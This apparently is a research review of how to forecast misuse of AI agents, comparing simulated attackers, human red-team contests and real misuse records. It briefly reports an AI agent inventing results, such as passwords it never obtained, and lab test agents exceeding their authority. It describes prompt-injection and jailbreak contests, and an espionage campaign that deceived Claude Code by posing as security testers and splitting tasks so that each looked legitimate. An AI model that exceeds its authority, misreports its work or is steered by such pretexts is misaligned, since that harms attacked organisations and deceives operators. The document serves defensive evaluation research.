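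The estimate no longer matches the true rate if the mix of attempts changes or the shop fixes its data leaks. With refunds at 90% of attempts, the true rate is 15% and the estimate is 21%. Developers run tests to measure improvements such as stopping data leaks. If the shop stops all its leaks while refunds stay at 75% of attempts, the true rate falls to 7.5%, but the estimate falls only to 15%.

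Opposing biases of unknown size also add to the uncertainty. Suppose softening lowers the estimate by a factor of one to two, while excess patience raises it by a factor of one to four. The estimate could then be anywhere from half the true rate to four times that rate. Measuring either bias against people would narrow this range, but knowing only that the biases have opposite effects does not.

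## Simulated attackers compared with human red-teamers

To compare simulated attackers with people, researchers have mostly used recruited or volunteer red-teamers, because real misusers don't sign up for studies. Most of these red-teamers were trying to get a secret out of a chatbot or to plant instructions for an agent whose user is honest. None of the studies had people and a simulated dishonest customer attack the same agent with the same number of attempts, which a forecast of misuse would need.

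### People with and without scripts

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking protected language models. The security company Dreadnode runs the site and carried out the study. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret string. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but many people tried repeatedly, and a person who attempted a challenge eventually solved it in 48.8% of cases.

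| Approach to a challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |

Mulla and colleagues labelled sessions "automated" afterwards if the messages looked as if a person had sent them with a script, not because a model played the user. Crucible supplies code templates for scripting, and participants chose whether to use them. A session with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer counted as manual. Mulla and colleagues used a classifier and two language models to help sort the less obvious sessions. Anyone who used a script at any point in a challenge went into the automated group, even if they typed the winning message by hand.

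The study therefore compares people who used a tool with people who didn't. But *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites the rates of 69.5% and 47.6% to support having AI agents carry out the attacks.

Differences in which challenges the two groups attempted don't explain the gap. The success rates that Mulla and colleagues report for each challenge suggest that the manual group would have succeeded about 48% of the time on the automated group's mix, almost the same as its actual rate. Two challenges that nobody solved by hand lower this estimate. Without them, the rates would be about 54% for manual attackers and 71% for automated ones, which is still a large difference.

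Differences between the participants may explain more. Someone able and willing to write a script is probably a more experienced attacker, and might have done better by hand too. Participants were not randomly assigned to a method, so the data can't show how much of the difference in results is due to the tool and how much to its user. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Part of that difference comes from how sessions were labeled, since a script that succeeded on its eighth request would have counted as manual.

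People working by hand had a higher success rate than automated attackers on five of the 30 challenges, but most of those five had few automated attackers. On the challenge with the largest gap, the success rate was 41% for people and 25% for automated attackers, of which there were only about four.

Mulla and colleagues also report that manual attackers, when they succeeded, were 5.2 times as fast as automated ones. This figure is doubtful, because the median times they give, 1.5 minutes for manual attacks and 11.6 for automated ones, imply a factor of 7.7, and because they quote a manual solving time for a challenge that their table says nobody solved manually. They also point out that people rarely automate something they can do by hand in five minutes, so manual solutions would look fast in any case.

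*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes AIRTBench, a set of 70 challenges in which the attackers are AI models. The models solved up to 61% of the challenges, and on difficult ones they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people. That efficiency matters to a tester with a deadline, but the results are little help in estimating how often real attackers would succeed, unless those attackers use such models themselves.

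### People against a search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. Its aim was to show that 12 published defences fail against attackers who adapt to them, and it tested several defences of tool-using agents against both a program and human attackers. The attacks used instructions planted in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. These attacks aren't misuse, but the experiment shows why such comparisons are difficult.

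The simulated attacker was an evolutionary search program. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attacks, another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept the most promising versions to rewrite again. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The human red-teamers were more than 500 entrants in an online competition with a first prize of $8,000. They typed an attack, watched what the agent did and tried again. Both attacked a shared set of 29 scenarios, each of which combined a task, a defence and a model.

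| Attacker | Effort per scenario | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| All participants together | Usually fewer than 500 people, each trying as often as they liked | 100% |
| Best individual to try all 29 | Own choice | 75% |
| The two others who tried all 29 | Own choice | Below 69% |
| Search program | One run of up to 800 queries | 69% |

The program broke 20 of the 29 scenarios, and the best individual broke about 22. With so few scenarios, a difference of two could easily be chance, so on this evidence the program was about as good as one dedicated person.

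The 100% figure mostly reflects the number of people, because many entrants who each have a small chance of success are together almost certain to succeed. One person making many tries can be too. The program was run only once, and Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs would help it considerably, because results vary widely between runs. If, for example, each new run had a 30% chance of breaking any of the nine remaining scenarios, five more runs would break about 83% of them and raise the program's total from 69% to about 95%.

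In an appendix, Nasr and colleagues discuss two general obstacles to comparing human and automated attackers. The first is that human skill varies widely. Competitions attract both experts and beginners, and some entrants send large numbers of useless attacks, perhaps with a script, so the average entrant is a poor guide to what a capable person can do. The second is that each attempt takes a person far more time and effort than it takes a program. Giving both the same number of attempts favours people, who can think before each one, while giving both the same number of hours favours the program. A forecast of misuse should allow attackers as much effort as real misusers would put in, but this experiment did not measure that.

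A human success rate per submission depends on the rules of the contest as well as on the agent. In one of the competition's tasks, 12.8% of submissions succeeded against an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, and 32.5% succeeded when a filter screened the planted text. A filter that only removes suspicious text should not make an agent easier to attack, so the increase probably came from the attackers. Different people may have taken part, or the same people may have improved. The competition also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so someone who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting slightly shorter versions.

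### What public competitions measure

Public competitions provide much larger samples of human attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives details of the Gray Swan contest that Zou also describes. During a month in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios, and competed for prizes totalling $171,800. Participants could act as a dishonest user or plant instructions for the agent to find.

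| What the agent did wrong | Success by dishonest users | Success with planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopted a conflicting objective | 7.0% | not tested |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

For a shop worried about refunds, the most relevant figure is the 4.2% for prohibited actions by dishonest users. Nakash and colleagues' simulated customer, CRAFT, achieved 54% to 80% in its airline tasks. This gap doesn't show that simulated customers are more than ten times too strong, because CRAFT had the complete policy and faced different agents. Its rate also covers a fixed set of tasks, whereas contestants chose where to spend their effort and could try as often as they liked.

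The success rate also depends on the denominator. The contest produced about 62,000 successes, or 3.4% of all attempts, but the overall success rate in the paper is 12.7%, probably because it is calculated per user session, and a session can include several attempts.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a successor contest that allowed only attacks using planted instructions. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In three weeks, 464 people opened 271,588 chats with 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per chat ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could try an attack in several chats before asking for a verdict, and they requested 67,634 verdicts. The overall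 success rate was 3.2% per chat but 12.8% per verdict.

A few participants strongly influenced the result. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked almost unchanged across models and scenarios, and four of these families were each written entirely by a single participant. The largest family succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If its inventor had not entered, the same agents might have looked noticeably safer.

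Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. They rightly warn that the rates are not real-world frequencies, but I think "upper bound" is too strong. The rates average over good and bad attackers, so a good attacker with the same information would exceed them.

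Gray Swan has continued to hold the contest, most recently in June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, which develops Beam, is also co-sponsoring a public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in their deployed form. These targets are more realistic, but the attackers are still contestants.

### Whether models have overtaken people

Nasr and colleagues (2025) wrote that experts routinely outperformed automated attacks, and cited Li and colleagues (2024), among others, for the inventiveness of human attackers. By autumn 2026, this seemed to have changed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks from the Gray Swan contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but that their own automated attacker still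 works.

That attacker consists of several teams of AI agents. Each team starts with a different strategy, and its members test attacks on the target, share notes with one another and can look up the best attacks any team has found. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran it in 100 artificial scenarios against four versions of Gemini, with Google's external protections switched off, and against several open models. All the targets were less resistant to more capable attacking models.

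This doesn't yet show that models attack better than people. The figure of less than 1% comes from replaying attacks that people had devised against other models, whereas the automated attacker could adapt to each target. People might also have succeeded if they could adapt their attacks. Contestants also had to cause harm, while Kurakin and colleagues' attacker only had to trigger a random and usually harmless tool call. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals so that a model's knowledge of security wouldn't hide its tendency to follow planted instructions.

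If stronger models make stronger attackers, no fixed factor can convert simulated success rates into human ones. A factor measured with this year's simulator would be wrong for a stronger one next year, even if human attackers stayed the same.

### Which failures each side finds

Two attackers with the same success rate may succeed on different scenarios. If a program and a person each break 20 of 29 scenarios, at least 11 must be the same, but each attacker's other nine could all be different. In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, people broke every scenario, including nine that the program did not, so the program exposed no weakness that people had missed.

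Crucible provides some evidence in the other direction. On a challenge called deeptweak, none of about 17 people working by hand succeeded, but 9 of about 16 who used automation did. Nobody solved another challenge, popcorn, by hand either, though only about four people tried. One automated session on popcorn needed 614 attempts, mostly small variations on earlier ones, which few people would have the patience to make. Automation seems to help most where success depends on trying many similar messages. These results are therefore weak evidence about a simulated customer, who can usually send a few dozen messages at most.

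A count of broken scenarios also doesn't show how the attacker broke them, which a developer needs to know to fix the problem. Nasr and colleagues looked through the program's attacks and noticed no completely new strategy, but describe this as an impression "at a glance". Dziemian and colleagues studied human attacks more systematically. They had a model describe the tactics in every submission, grouped the descriptions by similarity and reduced the groups to 27 strategies, which they checked by hand. They then measured how often each strategy appeared and how often it worked.

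None of these studies used the same categories to classify human and simulated attacks on the same agent. That experiment would be valuable because it would show which human tactics the simulator never uses.

### Whether systems rank in the same order

A developer choosing between two agents mainly needs a simulator to rank them as human red-teamers do. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that a simulator can do this when the agents differ greatly. Without a defence, their program succeeded in every scenario when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in 75% when it ran on GPT-5 Mini. Human red-teamers also found Gemini models much easier to attack. In one task, 28.8% of their submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.5% or less against GPT-5 Mini.

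Smaller differences are harder to judge. The table shows three defences of GPT-5 Mini, which people attacked at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Defence | Program, share of scenarios | People, share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 47% | 0.4% and 0.9% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 69% | 0.2% and 0.3% |
| PromptGuard | 75% | 1.0% and 1.3% |

Spotlighting was the hardest defence for the program to beat, and Prompt Sandwiching was the hardest for people. But people attacked each defence in a different task, and some tasks may have been harder than others. People's success rates were also so low that a few more successes could change the order. A developer therefore couldn't rely on these data to tell whether the defences rank in the same order against people and the program.

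Two rankings of models can differ even when both come from human attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found that the order of the models stayed largely stable during their contest. They then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model that could process them. Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the most vulnerable model in the contest, had a rate of 45% in the replay, below Qwen3 VL 235B at 53% and Nova 1 Premier at 51%. Timing may also affect a ranking. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, when participants had already had weeks of practice, and this may have raised the success rate against it. A simulator whose ranking differs slightly from that of one contest may therefore be no worse than a second contest.

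### How red-teamers differ from real misusers

Suppose a simulated customer matched human red-teamers perfectly. It would predict misuse only if red-teamers behave like misusers, and their incentives are quite different. A simple model of a dishonest customer is that he makes another attempt if

*p* × *G* > *c* + *q* × *L*

where *p* is his chance of success, *G* what he would gain, *c* the cost of his time, *q* the chance that the shop catches him and *L* what he would then lose. Suppose that a refund is worth $80 and he has a 5% chance of getting it, so the attempt is worth $4. It costs him $2 of his time, and there is a 2% chance that he will lose an account worth $200 to him, which adds another $4. He doesn't try. A red-teamer with the same chance at an $80 prize risks nothing, because the organiser has invited him to attack, so he pays only the $2 and goes ahead.

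The same reasoning can make red-teamers less persistent than misusers. A criminal who finds a reliable way to obtain refunds can use it hundreds of times, so it may be worth far more to him than a contest prize is to an entrant. Prizes also influence which attacks people look for. The 2025 Gray Swan contest rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first, while the contest run by Nasr and colleagues rewarded short attacks, even though message length doesn't matter to dishonest customers.

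Human red-teamers are not uniformly more skilled than the people who misuse deployed agents. On Crucible, a website about attacking AI, 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. Few dishonest customers would choose to visit such a site, but some professional fraudsters are probably more capable than most Crucible users.

Professional red-teamers work under further constraints. Unlike dishonest customers, some have managers who would rather they failed. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. Most worked with systems that produce text or images, and few with agents. One said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the defenders should win. Another said managers ordered his team to stop work on a weather-forecasting system after the team found a serious weakness in its design.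 A tester at a social media company had to keep to a list of keywords.

One of these constraints came from a manager who told a red-teamer to use his imagination and avoid methods already documented online, reasoning that the engineers would have fixed them. But a misuser who finds a working method online has good reason to copy it. A red team that follows such an instruction will overrepresent original attacks and miss any documented ones that the engineers haven't fixed.

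Ren and colleagues' interviews also show that human red-teaming can involve a model. Of the 15 people in the main part of the study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, and some called them inaccurate or poorly suited to the work. One of the others used ChatGPT to turn one piece of misinformation into many versions, and his whole team adopted the method. Contestants may do something similar without telling the organisers, so a human benchmark can already contain model-written attacks. Real misusers can use the same tools, so excluding such attacks wouldn't necessarily make the benchmark more realistic.

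To make its tests more realistic, one interviewee's firm recruits particularly aggressive users, whom it calls "high-quality users", to cause disruption alongside its professional testers. These users may know tricks that security specialists wouldn't think of. But the firm selects them for their aggression, so they don't represent the customer who tells one lie about a delivery date, and once recruited they no longer have to worry about the consequences. Ren and colleagues give no success rates for them. Their behavior as ordinary users, before the firm invited them to attack, would probably reveal more about misuse than their performance in the test.

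## What records of real misuse show, and what they miss

Companies that run AI agents have field data, the records of what real users did with a deployed system, including those who attacked it without being asked to. Field data could in principle provide the share of sessions with an attempt and the real mix of goals and tactics, neither of which a simulation can supply. It could also provide the success rate of real attempts. In practice, a case enters the record only if it passes some filter, and companies seldom publish the totals needed to turn their counts into rates.

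### How a case enters the record

Conversation logs are the least selective record of misuse. A company that keeps them has the failed and dull attempts too, and knows how many sessions there were, but someone still has to recognise the misuse. Outside researchers often rely on public collections such as WildChat, whose users agreed to share their chats, and a person planning a fraud has good reason to avoid a service that publishes what they type.

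Enforcement records cover only the accounts that a company noticed and acted against. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two sources of cases, the company's own detection systems and reports from users. What the record contains depends partly on the detector. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house, and 12,614 of them (84%) came from matching uploads with the digital fingerprints of known images. A classifier that looks for new images produced 2,018. Known images may be more common, but they are also much easier to detect. These cases involve uploads rather than attempts to manipulate an agent, but a detector for manipulation would also catch familiar attempts more easily than new ones.

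Threat reports add a second filter, because investigators choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the company's Gemini models, its own research and investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Google's latest update also covers misuse of other companies' tools, according to Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page. Because cases from such different sources don't come from a single population of users, it is unclear what number to divide them by to get a rate of misuse.

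Incident databases collect what others have published. Malpedia, a public inventory of malware and the groups that use it, has an entry for an espionage group called GTG-1002 that links to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Someone who found the case in both places would still have only one source. Malpedia tags Anthropic's September 2026 report with 37 groups but omits GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that the report discusses at length. Counts of misuse based on incident records should also exclude the 2026 cases in which laboratories' own test agents exceeded their authority, since no malicious user was involved.

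### What developers reported in 2026

The largest published number is also the hardest to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from a reported 690,000 in the same months of 2025. This doesn't mean misuse rose sixteenfold, because Anthropic also bans accounts for signing up from an unsupported location or breaching its terms of service, and it doesn't divide the total by reason. The count may also have become broader, since the 2025 edition of the page mentioned only the usage policy as grounds for action, while the 2026 edition adds the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of accounts alongside the bans, so readers can't calculate the share that were banned. The figure also counts accounts rather than people, so one person who registers 50 accounts with a script could account for 50 bans.

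Some of those bans were mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 11% of the number of appeals. For the previous six months, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans, or 3%. The bans may have become less accurate, or different people may have appealed. Neither percentage estimates the share of all bans that were wrong, because most users who lose an account never appeal, and those who do are more likely to believe they did nothing wrong.

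A smaller dataset has much more detail about methods. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations.

| Use of the model | Share of the 832 accounts |
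|---|---|
| Any method of evading defences | 84.4% |
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 6.5% |

About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so most of this misuse involved an agent. A tester could use the percentages to choose goals for simulated attackers of a coding agent, but they are shares of accounts rather than attempts. Movement inside a network appears in 6.5% of accounts but only 0.7% of observations. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because enough was known about them to classify their methods, which probably favours people who used Claude heavily or made little effort to hide their purpose.

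The dataset contains no attack success rate. Guru and colleagues give each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

OpenAI counts networks of accounts, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says it has disrupted and reported more than 40 since February 2024. Its 2026 reports are case studies. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams, fake law firms and political influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China, but doesn't give the number of accounts in each or a total number of users. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign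 from Russia* (2026) followed in August. Google's reports also describe types of use. In the last quarter of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In May 2026, Google announced the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

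These reports are good evidence of what some real misusers are trying to do. They are much less useful to a shop that wants to forecast undeserved refunds, because in nearly all the cases the user wanted the model's help in harming somebody else, whereas a dishonest customer wants the agent to give away its owner's money. Customers who got refunds by cheating would appear, if anywhere, in the shop's own records.

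### An espionage campaign that used an agent

The GTG-1002 campaign is one of the few cases with enough published detail to compare with a simulated attack. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

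The operators built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the work among several instances of Claude, giving each technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. People approved the important steps, such as the move from exploration to intrusion and the choice of which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

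In the espionage campaign, much of the agent's input came from software, and people stepped in mainly at the start and when decisions were needed. A simulated user may therefore be closer to this attacker in speed and stamina than to a dishonest shopper. But a typical test has one simulated user pursue one goal in one conversation, whereas this attacker spread its goal across many sessions. A judge who scored each session separately might find no violation in any of them, and the measured attack success rate would then be zero even though the campaign had broken into several organisations.

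The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Simulated users such as CRAFT tell similar lies. The larger difference is that the operators' framework recorded its progress, so work could continue over several days and pass from one operator to another. There is also evidence that the group later handed its access to other teams. GreyZone's simulated attacker was limited to ten messages. Testers could raise this limit, but they would also need to let the simulated user carry information between sessions.

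The goals also have different criteria for success. The operators wanted intelligence from valuable targets, so a few intrusions could make the campaign worthwhile despite many failures. The "handful" of successes out of about 30 counts targets across the whole campaign, so it can't be compared with a success rate per conversation. Anthropic doesn't report what share of requests Claude refused.

Claude also sometimes made up results, such as reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output. This is another reason to judge an attack by the application's records, as GreyZone does, rather than by the agent's account.

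The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, while the 832 accounts that Anthropic recorded averaged 46.8. Yet the group used only 30 of the catalogued methods, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the group chained methods together through an agent, which a table of methods does not capture. A test suite could therefore use the same methods as real attackers and still leave out this kind of chaining.

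By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, including lone individuals and criminals seeking money. Because Anthropic studied notable cases, this doesn't show that most misusers now work this way, but it does suggest that a simulated attacker modelled on the misuse of early 2025 would already be out of date.

### Test prompts beside real chats

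Case studies show what a few attackers did. Comparing the whole set of test prompts with the whole range of real requests requires a corpus of real requests. Kaur attempted this kind of comparison, using two common sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, and 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations that people had with chat models between April and August 2023. The queries are therefore three years old and do not come from people using today's agents.

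Kaur measured similarity in two ways. TF-IDF compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare words. The other method compares the texts' meanings, using vectors from a small neural network.

| Comparison | Similarity in words | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Test prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The test prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Kaur concludes that the two test sets cover a narrow range of prompts and do not represent ordinary traffic.

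The conclusion is plausible, but the ratio is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Requests on one narrow subject will resemble each other more than they resemble requests on all subjects. Real queries about cooking, homework and code also differ widely, so the similarity among real queries would be a useful baseline. Kaur's two other measures compare whole collections. The distances between test sets ranged from 0.014 to 0.022, and those between test sets and real queries from 0.014 to 0.020. If a set of harmful requests is about as far from another such set as from everyday chat, these measures may not be very sensitive to harmful intent.

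The main limitation for forecasting misuse is that nearly all ordinary users are honest. Kaur points out that a test set could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking whether it does would require a large collection of real adversarial conversations, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing test sets.

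A developer could privately compare its simulated attacks with the conversations that led it to ban users. This would show whether its simulated attackers resemble the ones it catches.

### Who gets caught

Detectors catch some attackers more often than others. Suppose a shop has 500 misuse attempts in a million sessions, 400 crude and 100 skilled, and its detector catches 20% of the crude attempts and 2% of the skilled ones.

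| Kind of attempt | Real number | Detected | Real share | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 400 | 80 | 80% | 98% |
| Skilled | 100 | 2 | 20% | 2% |
| Total | 500 | 82 | 100% | 100% |

In general, if *wᵢ* is the real share of attempts of kind *i* and *dᵢ* the chance of detecting one, then

recorded share of *i* = *wᵢdᵢ* / Σ *wⱼdⱼ*

The proportions of different kinds of misuse in the record are accurate only if the detector catches every kind at the same rate. If that rate were only 2%, the record would be small, but the proportions would still be right on average.

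The distortion also affects forecasts. Suppose 5% of the crude attempts and 50% of the skilled ones succeed. The shop then suffers 20 + 50 = 70 successful attacks, a success rate of 14%. A tester who measures both rates perfectly in simulation, but weights them by the recorded mix, estimates a success rate of 6.1%. If he also treats the 82 recorded attempts as the total, he forecasts five successful attacks instead of 70.

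Published cases can overstate the share of skilled attempts even when enforcement records understate it. Suppose investigators catch 2 skilled cases and 80 crude ones, then publish half of the skilled cases and 1% of the crude ones. On average, they publish 1 skilled case and 0.8 crude ones. In this example, skilled attempts make up 20% of all real attempts, 2% of the enforcement record and 56% of published cases. This may be why threat reports seem to feature so many capable attackers, although the real detection and publication rates are unknown.

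Detection can also depend on whether the attack worked. A refusal is easy to find in a log, but a refund obtained by lying about a delivery date looks like any other refund. If the shop flags 30% of the 430 failed attempts and 5% of the 70 successful ones, the success rate in its records will be 2.6%, when the true rate is 14%. Incident records have the opposite bias, because a failed attempt usually causes no incident.

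Changes in detection can look like changes in behaviour. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months of their study to 56.1% in the second. They interpret this as attackers using AI for riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The odds that a recorded account was medium-risk or higher rose from about 0.50 to 1.28, so the whole increase could have occurred without any change in the attackers if these accounts had become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the dataset, relative to low-risk ones. They also cite growth in specific methods used inside networks, which supports their interpretation, but more detailed detection could have increased those counts too.

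### Divided, displaced and ambiguous misuse

Even if every case of misuse were detected, it would be hard to decide what to count, because one operation can use many accounts and an account can contain somebody else's misuse. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Activity under a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner, so a count of misusing accounts could include the victim instead of the thief.

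Attackers also split their work across different companies' models. OpenAI found a probable Russian influence operation using ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for another company's model. In such cases, each developer has a record of only part of the operation, which may look harmless on its own.

A refusal doesn't necessarily prevent the harm. In the February report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. A test would score the refusal as a success for the model. That score would be accurate as an estimate of the model's misuse, but it would overstate how much harm the safeguard prevented.

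The harm often happens where the developer has no records. OpenAI banned a network that ran a romance scam, probably from Cambodia. The network's messages suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and criminals may exaggerate when they report to their bosses. In the June cases, OpenAI could check public posts on X and found that most of them attracted little or no engagement. It also found related accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT but didn't appear to have posted any text from its models, so it would not have found that part of the activity in its own logs.

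A user's intent is often unclear from the conversation alone. The operators of the fake law firms most commonly used ChatGPT to translate messages. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators in OpenAI's October report mainly used OpenAI's models to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material. Honest people make the same requests every day. With simulated users, testers know the intent because they chose the goal.

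Some records deliberately include cases without bad intent. Guru and colleagues designed their risk score so that an inexperienced user who accidentally produced a working attack tool would still register. This suits a security team deciding what to investigate, but a forecast that counted such users as attackers would be too high.

Even a low rate of wrong guesses about intent can badly distort the record when misuse is rare. Suppose the shop's detector, which catches 82 of the 500 real attempts, also flags one in a thousand of the 999,500 honest sessions. The record then contains about 1,000 honest sessions and 82 real attempts. That total is more than twice the real number of attempts, even though the detector missed most of them. About 92% of the conversations that a tester might use as examples of misuse would come from people who did nothing wrong.

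## Forecasts from replayed real conversations, and whether agents notice a test

A company that keeps its conversation logs can also use them to forecast how often a new model will give harmful replies. Before release, it can give the model the openings of real conversations and count how many of its next replies are harmful. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, calls this deployment simulation and compares its forecasts with the rates OpenAI measured after release. The conversations came from ordinary ChatGPT users, including any who misused it, rather than from recruited attackers or models playing them.

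Replay is attractive for forecasting misuse because a random sample of real conversations contains misuse attempts at their true frequency, with their true mix of goals and tactics. A shop that replays a million conversations and finds 75 undeserved refunds doesn't need a separate estimate of how many customers cheat.

### How the replay works

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how a new model, X, will behave and has conversations people had with its predecessor, Y. The method has five steps.

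1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. X writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for the model that grades the replies, and count the faults. The share of replies with a given fault, *r*(X→Y), is the forecast.
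5. After release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with X and compare the resulting rate, *r*(X), with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The grader looked for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as harassment, and the other nine are mostly deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. The two closest to misuse, violent and non-violent wrongdoing, cover replies that comply with requests about illegal conduct.

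Using one grader for both the forecast and the outcome makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all well-disguised fraud both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two baselines. One uses the previous model's rate of misbehavior as the prediction for the new model. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user messages selected because they made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are the study's closest equivalent to an adversarial test, and they exist for nine of the 20 categories.

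The raw failure rates on the selected prompts are far higher than those in real use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the harassment prompts, but only 63.4 of every 100,000 of its real replies contained harassment, which makes the test rate about 330 times the real one. For sexual content the ratio is about 60, and for violence it is more than 1,200. No single conversion factor could turn such test results into forecasts. Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line for each category,

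log *q* = α log *x* + β

where *x* is the failure rate on the selected prompts and *q* the rate in real use. Each line has two parameters and rests on only three earlier models, so it can easily go wrong. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4.

### How accurate the forecasts were

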